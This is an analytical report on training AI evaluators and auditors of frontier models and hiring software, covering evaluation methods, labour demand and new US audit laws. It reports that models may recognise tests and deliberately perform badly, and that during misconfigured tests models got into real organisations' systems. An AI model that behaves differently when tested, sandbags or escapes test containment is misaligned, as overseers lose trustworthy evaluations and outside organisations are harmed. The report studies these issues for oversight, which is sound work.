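Models are increasingly aware of being tested, which makes a clean result even weaker evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes this growing awareness, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it has clearly undermined the validity of some existing evaluations.

The University of Oxford's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* compares the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The cars switched to a cleaner mode during laboratory tests, and on the road they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the American limit. Volkswagen's engineers designed the cars to do this, whereas a model may learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it. In both cases, repeating the same test wouldn't reveal the problem. Even if a model doesn't treat tests differently,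 a long series of tests without a failure limits the likely failure rate only for situations like those tested.

How far trained evaluators can help depends on the risk. For misuse, they only have to get more out of a model than an attacker would, not discover everything it could do, and they may have advantages such as a version of the model without safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, at least against amateurs, though they think current evaluations fall well short. Outdoing the attacker is much harder if the attacker is a government or if someone steals the model. Better elicitation directly improves evaluators' odds of doing so, so it makes sense to train people in it.

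A model that would act against its developers may be better at using its abilities than any tester is at drawing them out, and it might deliberately do badly on tests. Barnett and Thiergart think that more thorough testing can't solve this problem as long as evaluators rely on observing behaviour. If they are right, training more people in the same methods won't solve it either. Access to models' internals might help, but only if researchers can learn to interpret what they find.

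This is the strongest of the five objections because it applies even to excellent evaluators. It defeats the claim that trained evaluators can certify a frontier model as safe, but not the more modest claim that they can find dangers in time for someone to respond. Barnett and Thiergart themselves call evaluations valuable tools.

Courses can at least teach people not to overstate a clean result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that reports describe the system version, the test environment, the elicitation method and the assumptions linking the observed behaviour to a real risk. An official who reads that two people using a named set of tools failed to get a model to complete an attack in three weeks has a better idea of what is still unknown than one who reads that the model "cannot" do it.

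### Tests that cause harm

In 2026 several AI developers, including Anthropic, disclosed that during badly configured tests their models had got into the systems of real organisations that had not agreed to take part. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, explains why testing can be riskier than ordinary use. Evaluators may deliberately relax safeguards to observe behaviour the safeguards would otherwise suppress. The model may also be an agent that keeps revising its plan and trying again, and it may have abilities nobody expected.

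These incidents are a good reason for caution, because a programme that teaches a hundred people to build hacking agents adds a hundred people who could connect one to the wrong network. Some tests of dangerous capabilities may not be worth running if a less realistic test would answer the question. The most dangerous tests are probably safer with a few experienced teams that have secure equipment than with many enthusiastic beginners.

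They are also an argument for better training. Someone has to decide what a test agent can access, check that the restrictions work, watch the run and know when to stop it. A course can have students practise these skills on a harmless target before they work with a powerful model. ARENA's lessons on AI control are relevant to these skills.

But training has limits. The developers that disclosed these incidents employ some of the most experienced people in the field, so a shortage of basic knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Well-trained people can still make mistakes when they are rushed or poorly supervised. The objection is strong against a course that teaches students to build agents without teaching them how to contain them, but much weaker against evaluator training as a whole. Similarly, a laboratory accident is a reason to train microbiologists in safety and restrict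 some experiments, not to stop training them.

### Three definitions of safety work

Some of the disagreement is about what "safety work" means. People use at least three definitions, and a course can meet one but not another.

A definition based on intent counts work as safety work if the people doing it are trying to make AI safer. ARENA's admissions rule relies on something like this. The definition is easy to apply, but it includes anything well-meaning people do, however useless. Ren and colleagues complain that research is often called safety research simply because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it.

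A test based on content counts work as safety work if it concerns safety in particular. Ren and colleagues define safety research by goals that researchers can empirically separate from general improvements in capability. Applied to a syllabus, this definition includes lessons on measuring a model's knowledge of weapons or containing an untrustworthy model, but excludes lessons on sending prompts from a program or making an agent more effective, because a product engineer needs those just as much.

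Work counts as safety work on the expected-effect definition if, on average across the ways things might turn out, it leaves the world safer than it would otherwise have been. The ControlAI adviser relies on this definition in the attack and doesn't deny that evaluators mean well. It is the hardest definition to apply, because the effect depends on who takes the course, what they would have done without it and whether anyone acts on their results.

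The difference is clearest when the same lessons go to different people. For example, an AI company could buy ARENA's evaluation week and teach it, unchanged, to engineers who improve its commercial agents.

| Definition | ARENA's evaluation week | The same week for product engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Passes | Fails, unless the engineers want to make their products safer |
| Content | Passes in part | Passes in part, since the lessons are identical |
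| Expected effect | Depends on graduates' jobs and on what happens to their results | Probably fails, unless the engineers start to catch dangerous faults |

A funder that wants to reduce harm should care most about the expected effect. The other two definitions are useful mainly as clues to it. Good intentions make a graduate more likely to choose a job in safety, and specialised content is less useful to someone who works elsewhere, but neither is a reliable guide. A plain statistics course for the officials who read developers' test reports could make AI safer without covering anything specific to safety. A course entirely about dangerous capabilities could make AI less safe if most of its graduates went on to build better agents.

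## Whether one training can serve both targets

Some supporters of evaluator training think it matters less than it seems whether a course trains people to evaluate hiring software or frontier models. They see evaluation as a discipline, like statistics, and think someone who has learned it properly can apply it to whatever harm needs measuring. If they are right, a funder can pay for a course without first choosing between present harms and catastrophic risk.

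### Evaluation as a discipline

The Valencia programme is the clearest attempt to act on this view. Mason-Williams, who took the course, writes that one of its purposes was to position AI evaluation as an academic discipline. The organisers argue that AI safety is becoming a well-defined research area, so it should have academic courses as well as bootcamps, online courses and mentored research. They accept that people can do great work without an academic background, but think credentials may help decision-makers judge whose work is reliable.

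Burden and colleagues think that people often confuse evaluation methods, because "evaluation" can mean a benchmark to one person and red-teaming to another. Someone who knows only one method may not notice what it misses, or know which other method would make up for it. In their example, a regulator who asks for a "capability evaluation" wants to know whether a system is safe to release, while a company that asks for one wants to know whether the system can take over some of its work.

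Hernández-Orallo, who leads the Valencia programme, wrote that survey with three co-authors. They sorted evaluation papers into six schools by goals, methods and research cultures.

| School | What it measures | What it borrows | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmarking** | Average performance on standard tasks, to compare systems | Mostly AI's own tradition of shared tasks and competitions | 57% |
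| **Evals** | Unsafe behaviour and dangerous abilities, often in the worst case | Security and biology | 10% |
| **Construct-oriented** | The abilities behind the scores | Psychometrics and cognitive science | 12% |
| **Exploratory** | Whether a specific hypothesis about a system's behaviour is right | Controlled experiments from psychology | 14% |
| **Real-world impact** | What changes when people use a system, and at what cost | Randomised trials from the social and clinical sciences | 3% |
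| **Test, evaluation, verification and validation** | Whether a system stays within defined limits | Software verification and control engineering | 8% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a few papers belong to two schools.

None of the schools belongs to only one target. Fairness, for example, comes up in benchmarking, evals and studies of real-world impact. This supports the Valencia organisers, since a student who knows all six schools has more ways to approach either target. But Burden and colleagues found that the schools often develop in isolation, use conflicting terms and overlook each other's work. Developers of leading models commonly combine benchmarks with evals, but other combinations are fairly rare, so the single discipline is still more a proposal than established practice.

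Methods borrowed from the study of people can also fail when applied to AI models. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a study that gave language models personality questionnaires designed for people. A tendency to answer in a particular direction regardless of the question accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the models' apparent personalities, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in humans. In a more successful example from the same issue, researchers used item response theory to forecast benchmark results from a tiny fraction of the questions. A course in psychometrics is useful in both cases, provided it teaches students to check whether a method still works on a machine.

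### The network that dropped "safety"

Governments have also started to present evaluation as a science of measurement. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Their *Mission statement* (2024) listed their aims as advancing AI safety, helping governments and society understand the risks, and suggesting solutions to minimise harm. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The news service MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

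The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the group's new name reflected its evolving priorities and the need for measurement to keep pace with the technology. It added that public trust is vital to the adoption of AI, which it expects to bring jobs and innovation. It didn't explain why the new name leaves out "safety".

American politics may partly explain the network's change of name. The United States is a member, and it had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation earlier in 2025. In 2026 the standards agency NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats as part of a shift under President Trump. No public evidence shows that American pressure changed the network's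 name, but because it may have, the change is only weak evidence that testers had found they all belonged to one discipline.

The network's work is better evidence. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise in which its members used shared methods to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity problems. The International Network's 2026 guide for outside evaluators uses both cyber misuse and a hiring tool as examples. With a hiring tool, an employer might care most about recall (not missing strong candidates) or precision (not letting weak ones through).

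The tool is usually audited to check whether it treats women and men alike, and neither recall nor precision measures that. The guide also leaves out red-teaming, most of what is specific to testing agents, uplift studies, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. Its writers may cover some of these later, but so far they have agreed on a common method mainly by leaving out the parts of the work that differ most.

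NIST has divided its renamed consortium in a similar way. One task group works on evaluation methods in general, and another on chemical and biological security.

### A hiring tool that passes fewer women

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and a hiring tool passes 60 of the women and 100 of the men.

- Selection rate for women: 60 / 200 = 30 per cent
- Selection rate for men: 100 / 200 = 50 per cent
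- Impact ratio: 30 / 50 = 0.6

The ratio is well below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule of thumb. An auditor who wants only to describe what happened to these 400 people can stop here, because the record is complete. But an auditor who wants to know how the tool would treat future applicants has to treat the 400 as a sample and allow for chance. A standard method puts a 95 per cent confidence interval around the logarithm of the ratio:

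ln(0.6) ± 1.96 × √((1 − 0.3)/60 + (1 − 0.5)/100)

Converted back, the interval for the ratio runs from 0.47 to 0.77, entirely below 0.8. With 20 women and 20 men and the same percentages, it would run from 0.27 to 1.34, and the auditor couldn't be sure which group the tool favoured.

The ratio doesn't explain why women did worse. The tool may, for instance, reward an unbroken work history, which women are less likely to have and which may have little to do with the job. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes the legal question as "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Someone trained to test frontier models would recognise the question, which is close to the definition of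 construct validity.

Checking whether a hiring tool's scores predict job performance takes different knowledge. An auditor could compare applicants' scores with how well they later did the job, but the employer has performance records only for the people it hired. The auditor therefore can't tell whether some of the rejected applicants would have done well. The auditor also needs to know what the job involves, which may mean watching people do it.

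Some of the people affected may not appear in the records. If a deaf applicant gives up halfway through an automated video interview, the employer may never count that person among the 400. To find such cases, an auditor has to talk to applicants, including those who dropped out, and few statistics courses teach this kind of fieldwork.

The law can also change while the ratio stays at 0.6. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which American agencies adopted in 1978. They require an employer whose test puts one group at a disadvantage to show through a formal study that the test is related to the job (Mondaq, *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Title VII Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional*, 2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil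 Rights Act. The office would presume that common procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job.

In October the EEOC submitted for review a rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines, planned to take effect in January 2027. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the rule wouldn't by itself end employers' liability, which comes from the Civil Rights Act. A separate proposal could remove the main federal requirement to collect applicants' race and sex. Without that information, nobody could calculate the impact ratio. An auditor who learned the law in 2025 may therefore have to relearn much of it, although the statistics lessons will still hold.

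### A model that fails sixty times

Now suppose an evaluator asks a frontier model to carry out a dangerous task 60 times, and the model fails every time. Its true success rate could still be above zero. To find out how far above, the evaluator looks for the success rate p at which 60 failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9 per cent

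The 95 per cent upper bound falls slowly as the evaluator adds attempts. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 failures in a row, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

A bound of 4.9 per cent is less reassuring than it may sound, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had a 4.9 per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one success 99 per cent of the time. An average can be useful for describing how a hiring tool treats a group of applicants, but an attacker attempting a dangerous task may need only one success.

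The calculation also assumes that the 60 attempts are independent. Suppose the evaluator runs five versions of the task twelve times each, and the model either always succeeds or always fails on a given version. The evaluator then has five independent results instead of 60, and the upper bound rises from 4.9 to 45 per cent.

Even with 60 independent attempts, the bound applies only to the prompts, tools and effort that the evaluator used. Better scaffolding could produce a different result, as it did on GPT-4 Turbo's hacking test. The calculation is also invalid if the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

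A hiring auditor often has records of the decisions being audited, but an evaluator of frontier models usually has only a substitute task. The evaluator then has to use a threat model to extrapolate from that task to an attack that may never have happened.

The evaluator must also keep the test itself from causing harm. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), from the news agency Report, says that around 400 scientists called in October 2026 for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They wanted developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first, and anyone testing cyber-capable models to adopt strict containment immediately. A hiring auditor has to protect applicants' personal data, but carelessness in a hiring audit is unlikely to cause an attack on another company.

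### The same principles, opposite instructions

The two jobs share enough material for a common course. Both calculations would fit in an introductory statistics course. People in both jobs also have to choose what to sample, state how uncertain they are, argue that the test measures what matters, and report enough for others to check. The AI Security Institute lists validity, uncertainty estimates and transparent reporting among the points on which members of the international network agree. In June 2026 the AI Evaluation Digest reported that a separate project, Evals-Consensus, had published guidance on constructing, documenting, using and reporting evaluations, after a public consultation and a structured survey of experts.

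But the same principle can lead to opposite instructions for auditors and evaluators. A hiring auditor should test the tool as the employer uses it. If the auditor kept rewording the tool's prompts until the impact ratio rose above 0.8, the audit would no longer describe the tool the employer uses. An evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities should keep rewording the prompts, because an attacker would do the same.

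Members of the network reconcile the two targets with a general rule that evaluators should test either best-case performance or expected real-world use, depending on the objective. Students can learn this rule quickly, but they need much longer to learn how a competent attacker would rephrase a request or how recruiters actually use a score.

Reporting also differs. New York City requires employers to publish a summary of each bias audit so that applicants and researchers can read it. For frontier models, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian AI safety institute recommends being open about aims and methods but withholding sensitive material, such as datasets on chemical weapons and details of successful jailbreaks. An evaluator trained only to publish everything could give attackers useful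 instructions, and one trained only to keep results confidential would be poorly suited to auditing an employer.

Mason-Williams left Valencia enthusiastic about evaluation as a discipline, but convinced that each evaluation needs task-specific context and that "one-size-fits-all" evaluation should end.

Joint training makes the most sense where the two jobs overlap. If an employer uses a general-purpose language model to rank CVs, the auditor has to know that small changes in wording can change the model's answers. Evaluators of frontier models learn this early, but a traditional auditor may never have come across it. The jobs also overlap on fraud, which already harms people and could get worse with more capable models.

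A shared course can save teachers more time than students. Suppose, for illustration, that each job takes 400 hours to learn and that 150 of those hours are common to both. Teaching the common part to everyone together saves 150 hours of teaching, but a student training for one job still needs 400 hours. Only students who train for both jobs save time, studying for 650 hours instead of 800. A single 400-hour course for both jobs would have to leave out 250 hours of material.

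The Valencia programme made a similar trade-off. It covered methods broadly and left applications such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological and nuclear risks to small workshops in the final week. This is a sensible way to introduce a field, but a graduate with no other background would still need supervision to test a model for hacking, and would have to learn a good deal of law to audit an employer.

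### What each target implies

A programme can teach statistics before it chooses a target, but it has to choose by the time it selects students, seeks funding or decides what counts as success. The table shows what seems to follow from choosing each target.

| | Audits of hiring software | Tests of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom to admit** | Auditors, employment lawyers, occupational psychologists and people who represent applicants | Programmers, security specialists, biologists and statisticians who are likely to stay in testing |
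| **What to teach beyond the common methods** | Discrimination law, analysis of jobs, incomplete records and interviews with applicants | Elicitation, threat models, AI agents and containment |
| **Who should pay** | Employers and software suppliers, preferably through a common fund, and regulators for their own staff | Governments and philanthropists |
| **Which outcome to count** | Fewer errors in graduates' audits, unfair tools corrected or withdrawn, and fewer qualified people rejected | Dangerous flaws that graduates find and developers fix, and release decisions that change |
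| **How soon it could be seen** | Audit quality within about a year, and changes in hiring a year or two later | Fixes within weeks or months of a test, but an effect on catastrophic risk perhaps never |

The most immediate conflict is over admissions. A coding test like ARENA's is reasonable for people who will build AI agents, but it would turn away an employment lawyer who could be an excellent auditor. A programme for people who audit hiring tools also has less reason to ask whether applicants intend to work in AI safety, since knowing how to calculate impact ratios doesn't help anyone make models more capable.

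Employers and suppliers profit from hiring software, so it is fair to ask them to pay for training the people who check it. A common fund would stop a company from sponsoring its own future auditors. The same principle could justify a levy on frontier developers, but until a government imposes one, somebody else has to pay. The people a catastrophe would harm can't organise a course themselves, because they are too numerous and scattered and many aren't born yet.

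The difference in timing affects how much a funder can learn. Someone who funds training for auditors of hiring systems could compare the auditors' reports with later hiring records, and change the course if the reports are no more accurate than other people's. A funder of training for frontier evaluators can count the faults they find and get fixed, but has to rely on argument to conclude that this lowers the risk of catastrophe.

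### Which justifications carry over

The argument from measurement applies to both targets, because anyone who has to act on a test result is better off if the test measures the right thing and the report states the uncertainty accurately. This is a good reason to teach the methods both jobs share, but it doesn't help a funder decide which job needs additional funding more.

Credentials carry over only partly between the two jobs. A diploma can show a city department or an AI company that someone understands sampling and validity, but to enforce the city's hiring law, that person would also need to know what the law requires. A single title for both jobs could hide this gap, because the employers who most need a credential are often the least able to tell what it doesn't cover.

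The argument that evaluation builds trust and so encourages adoption also applies to both targets, but it isn't an argument for safety. If an audit finds an impact ratio of 0.6, the right response may be to stop using the tool, and an honest evaluation of a frontier model may be a reason not to release it. A programme that measured success by adoption would count both outcomes as failures. A more careful version of the argument is that evaluation helps people trust the systems that deserve it, which allows for evaluations that find a system shouldn't be used.

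The argument from catastrophic risk doesn't justify training people to audit hiring software, because an error in ranking job applicants is unlikely to kill a billion people. A funder that relies on this argument should count only the graduates who go on to test for catastrophic risks. Suppose a mixed course costs $2 million and trains 40 people. The cost is $50,000 per graduate, but if only ten go into such testing, the funder pays $200,000 for each of them. The other 30 may do valuable work, but the funder needs a different argument to justify training them.

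The argument for training auditors to deal with present harms is hard to extend to catastrophic risks. It relies on identifiable victims and on records that can prove an auditor wrong, and neither exists for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Much of the argument still applies to frontier evaluators who test for misuse that is already common, such as fraud, because banks and victims can often show whether the tests predicted the damage.

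## Whether evaluators are scarce, and who would employ them

Organisers of training programmes usually assume that employers lack evaluators and auditors. But the Valencia and ARENA courses each turned away more than nine in ten applicants, and METR has been recruiting well. For a funder, there is a shortage if one more trained person would lead to more or better evaluations. A long list of vacancies doesn't prove that, because employers may be unable to supervise the people who apply, or may want someone with ten years' experience.

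### What employers told MATS

In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. The technical organisations mostly lacked senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the supervision gets worse, so even organisations with money to spend couldn't take on many beginners. They looked for people who could work alone from the start.

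Employers had the most trouble finding people with "research taste", the ability to pick a promising question, keep the project to a sensible size and decide what to do next without constant guidance. An evaluator with research taste might notice that another hundred questions about hacking would add little, and that the team should check whether the model recognises the test. Employers also wanted people who could navigate large existing codebases. In governance, many technically strong candidates didn't understand how government works, including which agencies exist and how officials make policy.

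Junior candidates were plentiful and often talented. Employers still wanted people who could quickly run experiments for someone else's research agenda, which is roughly what a good bootcamp graduate can do. But most of the technical organisations expected people who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine work.

Frontier developers use their own engineering teams to fill most jobs that involve building safety measures into products, but they consider outsiders with specific expertise for research jobs. MATS Research gives evaluating language models as an example of such expertise, which is encouraging for evaluator courses.

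Employers also said that having worked with a candidate, or hearing a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A Valencia diploma may therefore help a graduate get hired at these organisations less than a mentor whose judgement the employer knows. Some interviewees thought three-month fellowships were too short to show who can work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

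MATS Research describes these findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It didn't count vacancies, and the interviews covered AI safety in general, so they can't show how many evaluators are needed. MATS also stands to benefit from its conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs. Its finding that employers can't absorb juniors is more credible, because a programme that trains newcomers gains little by reporting it.

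### Two thousand graduates a year

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed about three years of posts and documents on hiring and came to a similar view. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, at least 30 times the combined number who finished ARENA 8.0 or held places at Valencia. Most of these fellows won't be evaluators, but they will compete for some of the same jobs.

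The people Żurek thinks are missing include:

- senior researchers and research managers who can supervise the newcomers
- experienced heads of operations, without whom an organisation struggles to grow
- grantmakers, of whom only 30 to 60 work on AI safety worldwide
- information security specialists

The last group matters most for evaluation. Nearly half of the jobs at AI developers on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills, according to an analysis Żurek cites, yet very few programmes train people in AI security.

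Her review also suggests that some of the shortage may come from poor selection, with programmes rejecting some of the people employers say they can't find. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, yet many also leave places empty. Reviewers with thousands of applications can't spend long on each, and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well.

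Żurek relies heavily on posts by MATS, including the 23 interviews, so her review doesn't independently confirm them. She says she had been around AI safety for only four months, although she asked more experienced people for comments. The most recent good estimate she could find of how many people work in the field is from 2023. Without a newer one, it is hard to say whether 2,000 graduates are far too many or about right.

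### Why more juniors may not mean more evaluators

A simple model shows what follows if supervision is the limit. Suppose J juniors want jobs, S senior people can each supervise k of them, and employers have a budget M to pay juniors who cost w each. The number of juniors employed is then the smallest of three quantities:

juniors employed = min(J, k × S, M / w)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 juniors are looking for work, 200 seniors can each supervise three, and there is money for 1,000 salaries. Only 600 juniors get jobs. Training another 100 juniors or raising more money for salaries would not create any more junior jobs, but adding ten seniors would create 30.

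The model doesn't account for the possibility that better-trained juniors may need less supervision, which would raise k, the number of juniors each senior can supervise. If a course teaches people to check their own transcripts and question their own results, a senior might be able to supervise four of them instead of three, and 200 seniors could supervise 800 juniors instead of 600. Employers would then benefit from better training even though they already had plenty of applicants.

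Most future senior evaluators will start as juniors, so if employers stop hiring beginners, the shortage of supervisors will probably be worse in five years. MATS Research makes this point when it argues for training people who can eventually mentor others. But juniors take years to become supervisors, and they will only do so if somebody employs them in the meantime. A funder who expects dangerous models within two or three years has less reason to wait for this benefit than one who expects them in fifteen.

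Bringing in experienced people from other professions would be quicker. A security engineer who has led a team for ten years already knows how to supervise, and may need only a few months to learn how language models behave. Żurek thinks more programmes could still do a lot of good if they were aimed at more senior people or filled particular gaps. On this reasoning, the same five-week course could help a field short of supervisors much more if it admitted fewer students and more mid-career professionals.

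### What an evaluator's job requires

Apollo Research's advertisement for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025) shows what one specialist employer wanted. Applicants needed no formal background or industry experience, and Apollo welcomed people who had taught themselves. It did want them to have:

- designed and run experiments on evaluations, AI control or scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), and tested other explanations for their results
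- a record of excellent scientific writing
- broad experience of steering language models, for example by prompting, scaffolding or further training
- strong software engineering skills, especially in Python

Apollo considered experience with Inspect a bonus. Candidates completed a take-home test of about two and a half hours and had three technical interviews based on the work itself. Apollo advised them to prepare by building evaluations of AI agents in Inspect.

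ARENA's evaluation week is close to a rehearsal for this, and Monoid's research journal would also be useful practice. No short course can supply a record of research and writing, which may explain why people move from a bootcamp to a mentored fellowship before they apply.

Apollo's salary was £100,000 to £200,000. This suggests that good candidates are valuable, but not necessarily scarce, because Apollo competes with AI developers for the same engineers.

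At the end of 2025, Apollo Research (2025) was also hiring an "evals engineer" to run tests on models from major developers every couple of weeks. Its other openings were for software engineers, a specialist to manage relations with American intelligence agencies, and its first full-time legal and compliance manager. An evaluation company evidently needs several kinds of staff who would learn little about their jobs from an evaluation course. These are one company's openings, so they can't show what a government institute or an audit firm would ask for.

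### Illinois creates a job for auditors

Until 2026, demand for outside scrutiny of frontier developers in the United States depended mostly on the developers themselves. Illinois changed that in July, when its governor signed Senate Bill 315. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first American law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. DLA Piper (2026) sees a de facto national standard for developers' transparency emerging from the laws of Illinois, California and New York, but neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

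The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks. Each developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. If a developer promises in its framework to test before every release whether a model can help with biological weapons, for instance, the auditor would look for records that the test took place and that managers considered the results. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, explain any serious departures from the rules, and describe the audit's methods.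 The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days.

None of this requires the auditor to run a new test on a model. The job is closer to compliance auditing than to the evaluation work that ARENA teaches, although someone on the team has to be able to tell a serious evaluation from a token one.

The qualifications for auditors are loose. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* required the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins report the same requirement in the law as signed. The audit provision doesn't require a degree, an exam or any of the commercial certificates in AI auditing.

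The requirement also applies to the firm, not to each employee. A large accounting firm could perhaps meet it by contracting a few AI safety specialists and using its ordinary staff for the rest. Recent graduates who start their own firm might not meet it, even if they are highly skilled, because they have never employed such specialists.

The law firm Latham & Watkins expects the rule to leave developers with few auditors to choose from at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. It suggests that companies in nearby fields, such as cybersecurity or algorithm auditing, could develop the missing expertise before 2028. This is a forecast by lawyers who advise developers, not a count of auditors. The gap it describes is more specific than a general shortage of evaluators.

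The number of jobs may be small. If ten companies qualified and each audit occupied 15 people full-time (both figures are invented), the law would support 150 jobs, less than a tenth of the number of fellows Żurek expects in 2026. Penalties are also low for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's revenue.

A future federal law could replace the Illinois rules without ending demand for auditors. Under the Illinois bill, developers may follow federal rules instead only if those rules also require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

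### California registers auditors without requiring audits

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about who may assess AI systems. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a record of the bill with the Legislature's official summaries, the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. GovBuddy's *SB 813*, an August text of the companion bill, defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

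Registered auditors have to stay independent, give the client a signed report and pay an annual fee. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

But registration does not test auditors' skill. The official summary mentions no exam or minimum training, though the responsible agency can add regulations. Under an early draft, the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB1405* (2025), auditors would list any qualifications or certifications they had, but a client might not know which of these were meaningful.

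Opponents of the 2025 version called it premature because neither agreed standards nor a body of qualified auditors existed yet, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) presented the registry as preparation for audits that later laws might require. After the governor signed both bills, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, similarly told CIO Dive that they were a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. She added that safety audits work best when there are defined expectations to audit against. The registry currently restricts who can sell audits without requiring any company to buy one.

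California's other law, SB 813, comes closer to defining expertise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028 the state must take steps to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Officials still have to work out what counts as expertise, with advice from working groups. The bill's sponsor calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

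An earlier version of the law gave developers a stronger reason to take part. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The summary of the final law does not include this protection. Developers may still want an assessment to reassure customers, but it is harder to predict how many will pay for one.

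| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does it require audits?** | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | No | No |
| **Main date** | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |
| **Required expertise** | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting frontier-safety experts | None in the official summary | "Demonstrated expertise", which the state has yet to define in detail |
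| **Independence** | No financial interest between developer and auditor, and no payment that depends on the result | No interest or relationship likely to impair objectivity | Requirements still to come |

Some jobs may also come from outside the states. The European Commission has had powers to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026. In September Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded outside evaluators, and a White House accord with AI companies provided for an external auditor. Embedded evaluators will probably need enough experience to disagree with a developer's senior staff, so such pledges may mainly increase demand for the people who are already hardest to find. These jobs can also disappear if a company drops its pledge. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, which would give firms a better reason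 to hire and train staff.

### What else holds evaluators back

Even skilled evaluators can do only as much as their access to models allows, and Apollo and AVERI want developers to give them more. Illinois will help auditors by requiring developers to show them all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. But developers will be allowed to make auditors read it on the premises and to restrict note-taking, and it isn't clear that a right to see documents includes a right to test a model's internals.

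Funding also limits hiring, sometimes even when money is available. Żurek reports that grantmaking teams are so short of staff that they leave promising projects unfunded. A capable team of new evaluators could therefore fail because nobody had time to read its application. Żurek also estimates that well over half of philanthropic spending on AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which can't fund some whole groups of projects. Some larger organisations told MATS Research that they had room for more people but that internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring. Training more evaluators wouldn't remove these obstacles, though training grantmakers could ease the staff shortage at funders.

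Some government jobs require citizenship, security clearance or a particular degree, and policy work often means living in Washington or Brussels. A course can recruit people who already meet these conditions, but it can't make other people eligible. This is a particular problem for international programmes, whose best graduates may be unable to work for the government bodies with the best access to models.

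Independence rules make the pool of auditors smaller still, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. California's legislators seem to have faced this trade-off between independence and supply when drafting AB 1405. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, or from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law, according to its official summary, bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client while auditing it, and from audits where a financial, business or employment relationship would be likely to impair their objectivity. The change makes it easier to recruit people from AI developers, but also lets auditors seek a job with a client as soon as the audit ends.

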